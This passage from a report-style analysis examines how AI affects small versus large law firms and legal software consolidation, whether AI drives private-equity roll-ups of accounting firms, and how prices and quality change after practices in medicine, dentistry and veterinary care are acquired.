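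The gap may also arise because large firms have work waiting to fill the hours AI frees up, while solo lawyers have to find new clients first. The table records what people believe about their own firms. Clio also has an interest in the comparison, because it sells specialist legal AI and attributes part of the gap to small firms' use of general-purpose chatbots.

Clio's *Legal Trends Report* (2026) gives more favourable figures. In it, 64% of people at firms using AI said that it had helped revenue, up from 36% a year earlier. Firms using Clio's own AI recorded 8.1% more revenue per lawyer than comparable firms without it, or about $1,800 a month, which is much more than most subscriptions cost. But firms that are already growing may be more willing to pay for extra software, and Clio's comparison of its own customers can't rule that out.

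The legal software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025, 83% of them solo or at firms with two to five lawyers. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 69% used AI for work, up from 31% the year before. Overall, 46% said their firm had adopted general-purpose AI tools, compared with 58% of those at firms with more than 20 lawyers. The 58% figure is based on only about 65 people, so it could easily be off by ten points.

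Specialist legal tools may widen the gap between large and small firms more than chatbots do. MyCase's *AI Adoption in Law Firms*, which draws on 8am's previous survey, reports that 39% of firms with more than 50 lawyers used legal-specific AI, about twice the rate at smaller firms. Above the Law's *Lessons from the ABA’s Second Report on the Next Phase* (2025) describes the most advanced legal tools as too expensive for many small firms and warns of a split into technology "haves" and "have-nots".

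Yet most small firms don't name price as their main barrier. In 8am's survey, 24% called cost a significant barrier, compared with 46% for data security and 42% for ethical concerns. In Clio's survey, 27% of solo lawyers and 33% of small firms said finding time was the biggest hurdle to adopting new technology. These answers are consistent with the earlier estimate that an owner's hours can cost a small firm more than the subscription.

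Some lawyers argue that small firms have the advantage because they can start using a tool while a large firm is still reviewing its risks. Hibbert, in *Faster, leaner, smarter*, makes this argument about British firms, citing an estimate that AI saves a lawyer 140 hours a year. Hibbert runs Nexa Law, an umbrella firm whose lawyers are self-employed and keep most of their fees, while the firm handles insurance, compliance and software. Hibbert ends the article by recommending that busy small-firm lawyers join such a firm. Lawyers who did so would keep much of their independence but would still be moving into a larger organisation to share fixed costs.

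### Law firms built around AI

Several start-ups have opened their own law firms instead of selling software to lawyers. Lawhive, which handles routine matters such as divorces and landlord disputes, began by offering automation software to small firms in Britain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm* that many firms turned it down, partly because they worried that spending less time on cases would make their fees harder to justify. Lawhive then began competing with them. It has since raised another $60 million, and about 500 lawyers work through its three regulated firms, two in Britain and one in Arizona, which lets non-lawyers own law firms.

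Lawhive's chief executive, Pierre Proner, told Kahn that tasks such as invoicing and signing up clients account for up to 70% of costs at many small firms, and that lawyers on the platform earn up to 2.8 times what a traditional practice would pay them. Lawhive's revenue of just over $35 million a year is about $70,000 for each of the 500 lawyers, before the company takes its share. Many of them are probably part-time or new, and few can be earning close to 2.8 times traditional pay. But Lawhive grew sevenfold in a year, and if it keeps growing it could draw clients and lawyers away from independent practices without buying any of those practices.

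Other new firms compete for business clients, which puts them up against larger law firms.

| Firm | Work | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Law | Outside counsel for large institutions, priced by outcome | $120 million in July 2026, by its affiliate Norm Ai |
| Crosby | Contract review for technology companies | $60 million |
| Blackletter | A new firm built on its own AI | $6 million |
| General Legal | Business legal services | $12 million |

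The figures are from The Next Web's *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation to build AI-native law*, The Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding*, Nichols's *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn’t want you to call his new law* (2026), and Stanford CodeX's *General Legal*. Crosby says the contracts it has negotiated are now worth just over $1 billion, up from $30 million last year, though a contract's value is a poor guide to the fee for reviewing it. Stanford CodeX lists General Legal, founded in 2025, as no longer active as an independent company.

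Established law firms have hedged their bets by investing. Cooley backed Crosby, and Norm Ai (2026) names the law firm Fenwick among its investors.

In Britain, the solicitors' regulator has authorised two firms that deliver their services entirely through AI. One of them, Garfield Law, recovers debts of up to £10,000. Many of its customers might never have paid a lawyer to recover such small debts, in which case it takes little work from existing firms.

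In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* (2026), the lawyer Eric Dodson Greenberg predicts that AI-built firms will take routine work and elite firms will keep the work that needs judgement, squeezing many midsize firms in between. Midsize firms' 5% growth in hours is evidence against this so far, but most AI-built firms were too small in 2025 to have affected that growth. Greenberg also expects more well-known partners to leave large firms and open small ones, because AI can do much of the work that once required a team of junior lawyers. Such departures would be the clearest case of AI working against consolidation, but the article does not count them.

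### Outside money for existing firms

An existing firm could raise outside money for technology despite the ownership rules by using a management company, as many dental practices do. Greenberg writes that the large firm McDermott is reportedly exploring such a deal, in which private equity would invest in its technology and business operations while its lawyers kept the legal practice. Similarly, investors fund the software company Norm Ai, while its affiliated firm, Norm Law, does the legal work.

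For a firm of McDermott's size, the main effect would be a bigger technology budget. In principle, an investor could instead run the back offices of a hundred small firms through one management company and spread the cost of AI across them. That would resemble the growth of dental chains and affect independent practices far more than a single deal with a large firm would, but it is not an established trend.

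### Mergers among software suppliers

Legal software companies have consolidated more clearly than law firms. An AI research tool needs an up-to-date database of court decisions to find cases and check that they exist. Casemaker and Fastcase, which both provided this data, merged at the end of 2020. Fastcase merged with vLex in 2023, and Clio bought the combined company for $1 billion in November 2025.

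According to a legal filing by the AI research company Alexi, described in LawSites' *Alexi Fires Back at Fastcase Lawsuit with Counterclaims Alleging Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026), only three companies now have comprehensive databases of this kind: Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Clio. Clio's finance chief has given the same number. Alexi says that Fastcase, which Clio has since taken over, was the only one of the three to license its data to independent AI companies. Soon after the takeover, Fastcase sued Alexi for breach of contract and stopped sending it new decisions. Alexi says it had to lay off two thirds of its staff and argues that the merger broke antitrust law.

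Clio denies this and says that Alexi's licence prohibited commercial or competitive use. In a June filing, Fastcase (2026) asked the court to decide the contract claims without a full trial. The outcome matters to small firms because Alexi sells its research as a standalone product, at a price it says is much lower than that of the larger companies' bundles.

The price of the data makes it hard for new suppliers to enter the market. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the research start-up ROSS Intelligence paid Casemaker $900,000 for its database in 2017 and agreed to pay another $50,000 a year for updates. A copyright lawsuit from Thomson Reuters led ROSS to shut down in 2021. ROSS now wants to reopen, and in October 2026 Clio asked a court to rule that it doesn't have to resume supplying the updates.

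Thomson Reuters has also won a ruling that protects its position. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court held that ROSS had no right to train its search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, the editors' summaries of the legal points in each case. Court decisions remain free to use. Two days later a small California law firm filed a proposed class action over Thomson Reuters' $650 million purchase of Casetext, an early maker of AI for lawyers. LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026) explains the claim that this was a "killer acquisition", meaning one made to remove a cheaper rival. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* adds that the complaint accuses Thomson Reuters of shutting down Casetext's platform. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

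If fewer suppliers mean higher prices, small firms would be the first to stop buying AI tools. In the earlier example of a $1,200 subscription, a firm needed 2.7 professionals to break even. Doubling the price would raise that to 5.7. A 100-person firm would keep the tool, but more than half of its yearly gain would go to the supplier. Suppliers' market power could therefore widen the gap between large and small firms while leaving both with less of the benefit.

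Clio's merger with vLex could also help small firms. A single system for research, billing and documents would save their owners the work of connecting several tools. National Magazine's *How Clio’s Big Moves in AI Will Affect Legal Practice* reports that the two companies have given free software to bar associations and legal clinics, and that some hope the merger will widen access to justice.

But having everything in one system makes it harder to leave. In a survey of British and Australian lawyers that the North Carolina Bar Association cites, firms that switched suppliers paid an average of £12,888 in Britain and A$24,861 in Australia to get their own data out. A large firm can afford such a fee or negotiate it away in advance, but the fee could exceed several years of subscriptions for a solo lawyer.

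Suppliers might compete with their own customers. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Rising Legal Tech Giants Will Dominate—Not Democratize—Practice* (2026) that a platform could start by matching clients with lawyers, then add a chatbot for simple questions, and finally open a law firm that draws on what it learned from its users. Lawhive has already gone from selling software to practising law. OpenAI may be interested too. *OpenAI Tried to Hire an AI-Native Law Firm's Team* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report that OpenAI opened a legal product to all ChatGPT Enterprise customers in November 2026 and tried to hire key staff from an AI-built law firm, which turned it down.

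## Is AI the reason investors are buying accounting firms?

AI didn't start the rush to buy accounting firms. Private equity deals rose sharply after 2020, before the current tools existed, and most buyers would have reasons to invest without AI. But some newer buyers, including Thrive Holdings and Numica, have built their plans around it. They own a tiny part of the profession so far, and the evidence that their tools raise profits comes from the companies themselves.

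### Deals since 2021

One of the earliest large private equity deals in accounting came in 2021, when EisnerAmper took investment from TowerBrook Capital Partners, according to Thomson Reuters. *Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025) covers more than 3,600 private equity deals in accounting between 1999 and 2024. Investment increased sharply after 2020, mostly in large mid-tier firms registered to audit public companies. By November 2026, ten of the 20 largest US accounting firms had private equity backing or were about to get it, according to *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners* (Stanciuc, 2026).

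The number of mergers and acquisitions among accounting firms rose 26% in 2025 and was still climbing in mid-2026, according to *Accounting firm M&A on the rise* (Cohn, 2026). *Accounting Firm M&A Had a Record 2025* (Bramwell, 2026) also names private equity as the main cause. The rise alone can't show whether AI contributed, because the wave of investment was already four years old.

Investors usually can't buy a whole firm, because state rules generally require licensed accountants to own most of any firm that performs audits. Instead, as in dentistry, the firm usually splits in two. The partners keep the audit firm, and the investors buy into a second company that does the tax, bookkeeping and advisory work and typically employs most of the staff. Accountants call this an alternative practice structure. State boards and professional bodies have been studying whether it threatens auditors'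 independence, according to CPA Trendlines' *How PE Drives Billing Rates Higher* (2026).

The split gives investors more than they get in dentistry, where a management company runs only the business side. Nobody needs an accounting licence to keep books or prepare a tax return, so investors can own the company that does this professional work. That is also the work that AI companies are trying hardest to automate, and any savings go to the investor-owned company.

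### Thrive Holdings

The venture capital firm Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's largest investors, set up Thrive Holdings in 2025 to start and buy businesses that could benefit from AI. That December, OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to place its own teams inside the companies Thrive Holdings owns (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals*, 2025).

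In August 2026, Thrive Holdings raised more than $2 billion from SoftBank and other investors at a valuation of $12 billion (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*). The company owns more than 70 businesses. Its accounting arm, Current, has more than 50 firms and over 2,000 professionals, and most of the other businesses are IT support companies. The valuation is roughly four times the total Thrive Holdings has raised, so investors are presumably paying for what they expect AI to do for these businesses.

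Current's firms average about 40 professionals, which is large for a trade where 86% of practices have fewer than ten employees. But they account for only about 0.1% of US accounting firms and 0.4% of the industry's workforce.

Crete Professionals Alliance, another accounting group that Thrive backs, said in 2025 that it would spend more than $500 million over two years to buy US accounting firms and equip them with OpenAI's technology (Reuters, *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up*). PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) reports that Crete has over 30 firms and more than $300 million in revenue. PYMNTS describes Crete and Current as separate groups, but Dina credits Current with results that OpenAI reported for Crete, so the two counts of firms may overlap.

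### How a buyer expects to make money

PYMNTS calls such companies AI roll-ups. They buy a small firm for its client relationships, then use their own AI to rebuild the work it does for those clients.

Suppose a practice makes a yearly profit of $740,000 on $2 million in revenue. A buyer pays four times that profit, or $2.96 million, and moves the practice onto an AI system that all the buyer's firms share. The accountants had been spending half their hours preparing tax returns, and the system cuts that time by a third. This saves a sixth of their total hours, which is enough to serve 20% more clients.

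If the practice finds those clients and its salaries, rent and other costs stay the same, its revenue rises 20% to $2.4 million. The extra $400,000 is all profit, which rises 54% to $1.14 million.

The buyer also has to keep that gain. If rival firms use AI to cut their fees and the practice has to lower its own by 10%, its profit is only $900,000 and the buyer loses 60% of the gain. A fee cut of one sixth would eliminate it. The example also leaves out the cost of the AI system and of finding new clients, though finding clients may cost little at the moment. *The fastest way to bring AI to accounting?* (Orekoff, 2026) describes a profession with more customers than it can serve. Orekoff runs Numica, which buys accounting firms, so the paper is also a sales pitch.

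### What Thrive's tax software has done

Thrive Holdings and OpenAI built Tax AI for Crete's firms. An accountant uploads a client's documents, Tax AI drafts the return, and the accountant corrects and approves it. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season, saved accountants about a third of their preparation time, and raised the number of returns they could handle by about 50%. All four authors work for Thrive Holdings or OpenAI.

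The two gains are probably the same result expressed in two ways, since an accountant who needs a third less time per return can do 50% more returns in the same hours. Crete's firms prepare tens of thousands of returns a season, so most didn't go through the system.

Thrive now gives the accuracy as 98%, but Dina points out that nobody has audited the company's figures and that the company hasn't published a baseline or explained what counts as an error. In their own account, Srinivasan and colleagues say drafts were "up to" 97% accurate, but that only a quarter of returns had at least three quarters of their fields right at launch. Six weeks later 86% did, which left about one return in seven needing a lot of correction. The improvement is still impressive, because the system was taking on harder returns at the same time.

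In the most dramatic example, a senior accountant spent 15 hours on tax preparation, down from 180 the year before. That 92% saving is far above the average of a third, so few other accountants can have come close to it. Srinivasan and colleagues don't compare Crete's firms with similar firms that used other software, which would be the most useful test of whether the acquisitions added anything.

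### Numica and two conventional buyers

Numica, a New York start-up, buys much smaller practices, with yearly revenue between $700,000 and $5 million. Stanciuc reports that it launched in June 2025, has bought seven practices, and has raised $21 million in equity and debt to buy more. According to *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA* (Gioino, 2026), the owners are ready to retire but can stay on to see clients. Numica's software keeps the books and files the taxes, and accountants check its work.

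Numica told Stanciuc that the profit margin at its first practice rose from 37% to 52% within two months, and that it expects 70% eventually. In the example above, the margin rose from 37% to 47.5%, so 52% isn't absurd. But the figure comes from one practice over two months, and accounting income is heavily seasonal. In a small practice, the owner's pay also often comes out of the profit, so the margin can change a lot when the owner retires, depending on how the buyer counts that pay.

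Smith + Howard, which is backed by the private equity company TPG, is a more conventional buyer that has grown partly by buying smaller firms. The Information's *Inside a TPG-Backed Accounting Firm’s Plans for AI and More Acquisitions* reports that the firm is preparing another round of purchases while still exploring how AI could handle basic work. It was evidently willing to buy firms before it knew how much AI could do for them.

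Some firms buy AI expertise directly. In October 2026, Citrin Cooperman, one of the 25 largest US firms, acquired the AI consultancy Rosetree Solutions (Hagy, 2026, *Citrin Cooperman adds AI consulting firm*). The stated purpose was to help its midsize clients install AI, so the deal was meant to add a new service as well as improve the firm's own work.

### Other reasons to buy or sell

Several explanations fit the same wave of deals, but they make different predictions.

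| Main reason | What we'd expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deals speed up once the tools work, and buyers favour firms with a lot of routine work | Deals rose in 2025, but the wave began before the tools and was largest among mid-tier firms |
| Retiring partners | Sellers have no successor, and they sell to buyers with or without AI | Fits Numica's sellers |
| Shortage of accountants | Buyers spend on pay and recruitment | Some firms have done so |
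| Cheap purchase prices | Buying slows as prices rise, and investors resell within several years | Buyers now outnumber sellers, and deals were still rising in mid-2026 |

Timing is the best evidence against AI as the main cause. Investors who bought in 2021 couldn't have been planning around ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. AI could still have led to more deals later. To show that it did, researchers would need yearly deal counts that separate AI roll-ups from other buyers.

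Retirement and the shortage of accountants give owners a reason to sell. Stanciuc cites a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that the number of US accountants and auditors had fallen by 17% in two years, with more than 300,000 leaving. Many owners of small firms therefore have nobody in the firm to take over. In CFO Brew's *Will PE save public accounting from itself or transform it beyond recognition* (2024), an adviser to many investor-backed firms says they are using the new money to offer better pay.

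The shortage also makes AI more valuable, because a firm that can't hire can grow only by getting more work out of the accountants it has. The shortage and AI are therefore not entirely separate causes. AI may matter most for practices like those Numica buys, which are usually too small to interest larger investors. Without such a buyer, the owner would still have retired, but might have sold to a neighbour or closed, and the clients would probably have gone to other local firms. AI may therefore have determined whether those clients stayed with independent practices.

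Low purchase prices could make these deals profitable without AI. Buyers tend to pay a higher multiple of profit for a large group than for a small practice, because a group depends less on one owner's relationships. Suppose the practice in the earlier example joins a group that later sells for eight times its yearly profit. The table shows the buyer's gain on that practice at different purchase prices.

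| Price paid | Gain if profit stays at $740,000 | Gain if AI raises profit to $1.14 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times profit ($2.96 million) | $2.96 million | $6.16 million |
| 6 times profit ($4.44 million) | $1.48 million | $4.68 million |
| 8 times profit ($5.92 million) | None | $3.20 million |

An investor that pays the lowest price doubles its money without improving the practice, but one that pays the highest price gains only if it can make the practice more profitable. We should therefore expect AI to become a more important motive as competition pushes prices up.

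AI may be starting to lead investors to buy accounting firms. *Firms balance independence vs. private equity funding* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a growing number of investors are making offers to accounting firms, and *Blueprint for a 'Cinderella story'* (Malik, 2026) finds more interested buyers than firms for sale. But investors can also raise profits without AI, such as by charging clients more.

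Investors also have many reasons to buy that don't involve technology. A list by TaxGPT, which sells AI software for tax work, includes steady demand in recessions and the chance to sell at a profit in five to seven years, with technology as one way to make the firms more efficient. AI could influence sellers too, even when the buyer has no plans for it, because an owner who expects AI to push down fees has a reason to sell before that happens.

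### Do accountants get more done with AI?

The main field evidence comes from Choi and Xie (2025). *Human + AI in Accounting* surveyed 277 accountants, nearly all users of one company's AI-based accounting software, and analysed the records of 79 small and midsize businesses. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. They also closed their clients' monthly books 7.5 days sooner and spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week.

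The 55% figure measures how many clients an accountant deals with in a week, not how many they can take on. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports no significant difference in the number of unique clients. An accountant with 20 clients might deal with 15 or 16 of them in a typical week instead of ten. Those clients may get better service, but a roll-up needs to take on more clients per accountant or do the same work with fewer staff. The 3.5 hours are a better guide to capacity, and would let an accountant do about 10% more work.

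Choi and Xie also acknowledge in their trial registration that firms in the field data chose to use AI, so better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt it. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that only about 10% of the surveyed accountants used AI daily, which makes the comparison less precise. A small experiment avoided self-selection by assigning AI at random. The accountants who received it categorised transactions faster and more accurately, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

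Stanford GSB reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the software indicated low confidence, while junior staff often accepted its answer anyway and gained less. This is a problem for a roll-up that buys from retiring owners, because the people best able to check the AI are about to leave. It may be one reason Numica lets owners stay.

Models have improved since those surveys (November 2024 and March 2025), but they still can't do the work alone. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records. The best model earned 56.4% of the points on the experts' marking schemes. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. The tests cover models available in July 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

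Checking AI's work can therefore use up much of the time that AI saves. Oliver's *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?* cites a survey by Sage, an accounting software company, in which nearly half of finance professionals said they spent more than 15 hours a week on this checking. That is more than four times the weekly saving on data entry in Choi and Xie's study, though the two groups may have used AI for very different amounts of work.

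### Renting the software instead

The accountants in Choi and Xie's study got their gains from software that a supplier sells, so a firm doesn't need a new owner to benefit from AI. Suppliers are also raising money. Basis, which sells accounting firms AI that prepares financial statements and tax returns, raised $100 million in February 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *AI-for-Accounting Startup Basis Hits $1.15 Billion Valuation*.

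A supplier can also spread development costs more widely than a roll-up can. Suppose a team of engineers costs $6 million a year. That comes to $3,000 for each of a roll-up's 2,000 professionals, but $300 for each of a supplier's 20,000 users. So sharing the cost of AI doesn't explain why an investor would buy the firms.

A better explanation is that an owner keeps more of the benefit from AI than a supplier does. In the earlier example, AI raised the practice's profit by $400,000 a year. If the practice has ten accountants and a supplier charges $5,000 for each, the supplier gets $50,000. A buyer gets the full $400,000, but first has to pay at least $2.96 million for the practice. The buyer can also require every office to use the system, while a supplier has to persuade each owner separately.

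Owning the firms may improve the software too. When an accountant corrects a draft, Tax AI records the change. Repeated corrections become tests, and a coding agent uses them to propose fixes, which engineers review. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this works well because Thrive owns the firms and its engineers can work directly with the accountants and their data. Getting the system to handle rental property income well took six weeks and a lot of engineering, a fixed cost that no ten-person practice could justify. A supplier could also learn from its customers' corrections, but only if they agreed to share confidential tax data.

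It isn't clear how much this kind of custom work adds. When Benchek and colleagues ran the models inside software built for accounting, scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average. That suggests a small firm with an ordinary tool could do almost as well as one with a purpose-built system. But their software couldn't learn from corrections, so the study didn't test the main advantage Thrive describes.

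Independent owners may also be slow to see what AI could do for them. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers and gave a randomly chosen group expert estimates of how much of their work software could already do. The estimates ranged from 57% of an auditor's core tasks to 100% of a tax clerk's, well above what most advisers had guessed. Advisers who saw them became more willing to adopt AI and expected higher revenue and profit. They expected wages to rise very little and did not change their hiring plans.

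An owner who expects AI to raise profits has a reason to keep the practice, or at least to ask a higher price for it. German advisers can be fairly confident of keeping the extra profit because a national schedule largely fixes their fees. American accountants don't have that protection, so a rival that uses AI to charge less could force them to lower their fees.

Thomson Reuters reports that most US accounting firms remain uninterested in private equity, but that investor-backed firms are pulling ahead in technology. The company sells tax software, so it benefits if other firms worry about falling behind. CPA Trendlines' *Why Small Firms, PE-Backed Giants, and Midsize Firms Are Headed in Different Directions* expects midsize firms to come under the most pressure, while many solo accountants choose to stay independent. A midsize firm is big enough to attract private equity but may be too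 small to pay for its own engineers. A solo accountant may need only a software subscription and a few hours of setup, at least until retirement.

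## What happens to prices and quality when independent practices are bought?

Prices usually rise after a hospital or an investor buys an independent practice, and most studies find that quality stays about the same. The largest price increases come when one buyer takes over practices that had competed with each other. Practices also tend to provide more care after they are bought, and patients probably needed some of it.

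### Lower costs and higher prices

A larger firm may be able to do the same work for less, for example by getting discounts on supplies or spreading the cost of software over more professionals. How much of the saving reaches patients depends on what alternatives they or their insurers have.

Suppose a visit costs an independent practice $100 to provide. A similar practice operates across the street, so an insurer would drop this one from its network rather than pay more than $140 a visit. If the two sides split the difference, the price is $120. A buyer then acquires the practice and cuts the cost of a visit to $90.

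| Owner | Cost of a visit | Most the insurer would pay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $100 | $140 | $120 |
| Chain from another city | $90 | $140 | $115 |
| Practice across the street | $90 | $180 | $135 |

If a chain from another city buys the practice, the insurer has the same options as before, so the price falls by $5, half of the $10 saving in cost. If the practice across the street buys it, an insurer that rejects the merged practice's terms loses both practices and has to send patients to the next town. The insurer would pay up to $180 a visit to avoid that, so the price rises by $15 even though the cost has fallen by $10. The merged practice would have to cut its cost to $60 a visit for the price to stay at $120.

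### When competitors get the same owner

The clearest evidence comes from anaesthesia. Most US hospitals sign an exclusive agreement with one anaesthesia practice, which negotiates its prices with insurers. *Painful Bargaining* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 roll-ups in which an investor bought one practice in a local market and then bought competitors, 50 in all.

Prices didn't rise after an investor's first purchase, but they rose by around 25–35% once the investor added competing practices. Investor ownership alone can't explain the increase, because the first practice was also investor-owned. Quality didn't change after either kind of purchase. In internal messages cited in a Federal Trade Commission complaint about three Texas roll-ups, the companies described a goal of gaining "negotiating leverage with commercial payors", meaning private insurers.

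Anaesthesia is probably an extreme case. Patients rarely choose their anaesthetist, and a practice that left an insurer's network could charge very high rates and send patients a surprise bill for much of the cost. That made its threat to leave more powerful than the same threat from a dentist would be.

Hospitals' purchases of doctors' practices have also raised prices. *Are Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Anticompetitive?* (Cooper, Craig and colleagues, 2025) examines childbirth claims from a large national insurer. After these purchases, doctors' prices rose by an average of 15.1% and hospitals' by 3.3%, with no discernible change in quality. The price of labour and delivery was $475 higher after two years, according to The Lund Report's *When hospitals buy physician practices, prices go up* (2025). *Growth of Private Equity and Hospital Consolidation in Primary Care* cites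 a similar, older estimate of 14% for doctors, based on 2007–2013 data.

A merger between a hospital and an obstetrics practice can raise prices, even though they sell different services, because it strengthens their bargaining position with insurers. If an insurer drops an independent practice from its network, the practice loses all its income from that insurer's patients. If a hospital owns the practice, some of those patients will find another doctor but still give birth at that hospital. The owner therefore loses less if negotiations fail and can hold out for a higher price. A hospital could also stop its doctors from delivering babies at a rival hospital, which would make insurers more dependent on it. Cooper and colleagues found larger price increases where a merger gave the hospital more scope to do these things.

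Hospitals also gain power by acquiring more doctors in the same specialty. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals' physician practice acquisitions reduce competition, raise prices, analysis finds* reports from the same research that prices for doctors who already belonged to a hospital rose by 9% when it acquired more doctors in their specialty. These doctors had the same owner before and after, so less competition is the most likely reason.

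The evidence on market power is weaker for colonoscopies. Arnold, Fulton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Equity Acquisition of Gastroenterology Practices and Colonoscopy Price and Quality*, compared 1,494 doctors in practices that private equity acquired with 2,550 in independent practices. Prices at the acquired practices rose by an average of 4.5%, or about $19, relative to the independents, and the gap reached 7.8% after three years. The increase was 6.7% at acquired practices with more than about a quarter of their local market, but the difference from the average could easily be due to chance.

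### Higher prices where clients still have a choice

Prices can rise after a practice is sold even when local competitors remain, as they did at some British vets. Six large groups own 60% of the country's veterinary practices, up from 10% in 2013. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated them, and its *Summary of the final report* (2026) finds that at least three of the five groups that bought practices raised prices there. Four years after a purchase, prices were 9% above the practice's earlier trend. The CMA saw no such effect at Linnaeus, a Mars Petcare group with around 180 practices, compared with more than 900 at the largest group.

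Some of the groups had lower costs than independents, partly because they could negotiate discounts on medicines, but the CMA found that they didn't pass the savings on to pet owners. Higher pay could explain at most about half of the groups' price increases. Pet owners weren't getting noticeably better service from the groups. The groups' net satisfaction score for quality of service was 76%, compared with 83% at independents. Their net score for cost was 26%, compared with 47% at independents.

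Clients of 89% of practices could choose between at least four competing firms, so a lack of local alternatives doesn't explain the price increases. But few practices published their prices, and pet owners often have to decide quickly and rely on the vet's advice. In internal documents, some groups linked price rises to an expectation that clients wouldn't leave. Independent vets could presumably have charged more too, so the new owners seem to have been more willing to raise prices.

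Something similar may have happened in accounting. Barrios (2026), in *How private equity is quietly rewriting the rules of professions*, reports fees for audits of employee benefit plans, which federal rules keep highly standardised. After private equity invested in an audit firm, its fees for the same plan rose 7–12% within a year and 20–30% within three to four years, relative to fees for similar audits elsewhere.

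Barrios considers market power the most plausible explanation, because the work hardly changed. Market power fits the later increases, since investor-backed firms often went on to buy other firms, but it fits the first year less well, because many hadn't yet made those purchases. In anaesthesia, prices didn't change until the investor bought competitors. The early increases in audit fees look more like those at the vets, with new owners making use of clients' reluctance to switch.

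Higher fees could also pay for better audits, but there is little evidence either way. *Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?* (Nykyforovych Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl, 2024) proposes a test that compares clients of auditors with and without private equity investment. *Audit Quality*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), lists possible benefits, such as better technology, and risks, such as pressure to spend fewer hours on each audit, but measures none of them. None of these sources has data on law firms' fees or quality after they take outside investment.

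### More patients and more treatment

A new owner can also raise revenue by changing how much work a practice does. The most detailed evidence comes from dentistry. Lite matched a large national insurer's dental claims from 2012 to 2017 to reports of private equity deals, then compared each dentist's billing while working for an investor-owned practice with the same dentist's billing at other times.

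Working for an investor-owned practice raised a dentist's revenue and number of procedures by about 7% each. The growth came from seeing more people, as dentists treated 12% more patients and billed 3% fewer procedures for each. Dentists who had been billing on their own had larger increases, 12% in revenue and 22% in procedures, so their average procedure brought in about 8% less.

Revenue from diagnostic work, which includes X-rays, rose by 7%, with about 4 points from higher prices and 3 from more procedures. Lite's abstract singles out X-rays, but the results don't separate them from other diagnostic work. The number of gum treatments rose by 6%, but the insurer paid about 5% less for each one, so revenue from them barely changed. Lite takes this as a sign that the new owners had found cheaper ways to provide the treatment, though the data don't include costs.

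The claims come from one insurer, so if a chain accepts that insurer's plans and a dentist's old practice didn't, the dentist will appear to gain patients even if they treat no more people overall. Lite also has no data on oral health. More X-rays could mean that dentists catch decay earlier, or that patients get extra radiation for little benefit.

A newer study by Nasseh and colleagues follows dental offices instead of individual dentists. Dental Economics' *How does private equity ownership really affect dental practices?* (2026) reports that offices raised their list prices by about 3.3% after private equity bought them, while insurers' payments stayed roughly the same. The increase matters most to patients who pay the list price themselves. Lite's results are compatible with these findings, because a rise in diagnostic prices and a fall in gum treatment prices could roughly cancel out.

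The offices also did more expensive work. Implants per visit rose by 14% after the purchase and were up 46% four years later. Lo Sasso, one of the researchers, concludes in *Private Equity's Dental Playbook* (Decisions in Dentistry) that the revenue came from a different mix of care, not from bargaining power over insurers.

Some of those implants may have been unnecessary, but acquired offices were also much more likely to become multispecialty. An office that hires an oral surgeon can place implants for patients it used to refer elsewhere, without any patient getting more treatment. Independent dentists also have reasons to overtreat. *What would John Maynard Keynes say about contemporary oral health?* cites British evidence that dentists on fixed fees created some of the demand for their own work.

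In primary care, the extra services look more useful. Brown University's *Private equity acquisition can expand primary care use by expanding workforce* (2026) describes a study of 225 practices that private equity bought between 2016 and 2022. These practices saw about 11% more Medicare patients than similar independent practices and provided roughly 13% more services per patient. Medicare sets its own prices, so an owner who wants more revenue from it has to provide more services or different ones.

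Much of the increase came from annual wellness visits, which rose by more than 20%. Medicare has long recommended these check-ups, but independent practices have struggled with the paperwork. The acquired practices also hired 17% more doctors and 40% more nurse practitioners and physician assistants than independents did. Doctors still billed for about 30% more services, and the study can't show whether that increased their burnout.

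Hospital ownership can change where patients go. Healthcare Dive reports on a study of Massachusetts from 2013 to 2017 that found patients had more specialist visits, emergency visits and hospital stays after large health systems took over their primary care practices. Spending rose, but readmissions didn't fall. Unlike an independent doctor, a hospital earns money from referrals, so we'd expect these results if the new owners' incentives had affected the doctors' decisions.

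### Effects on patients' health

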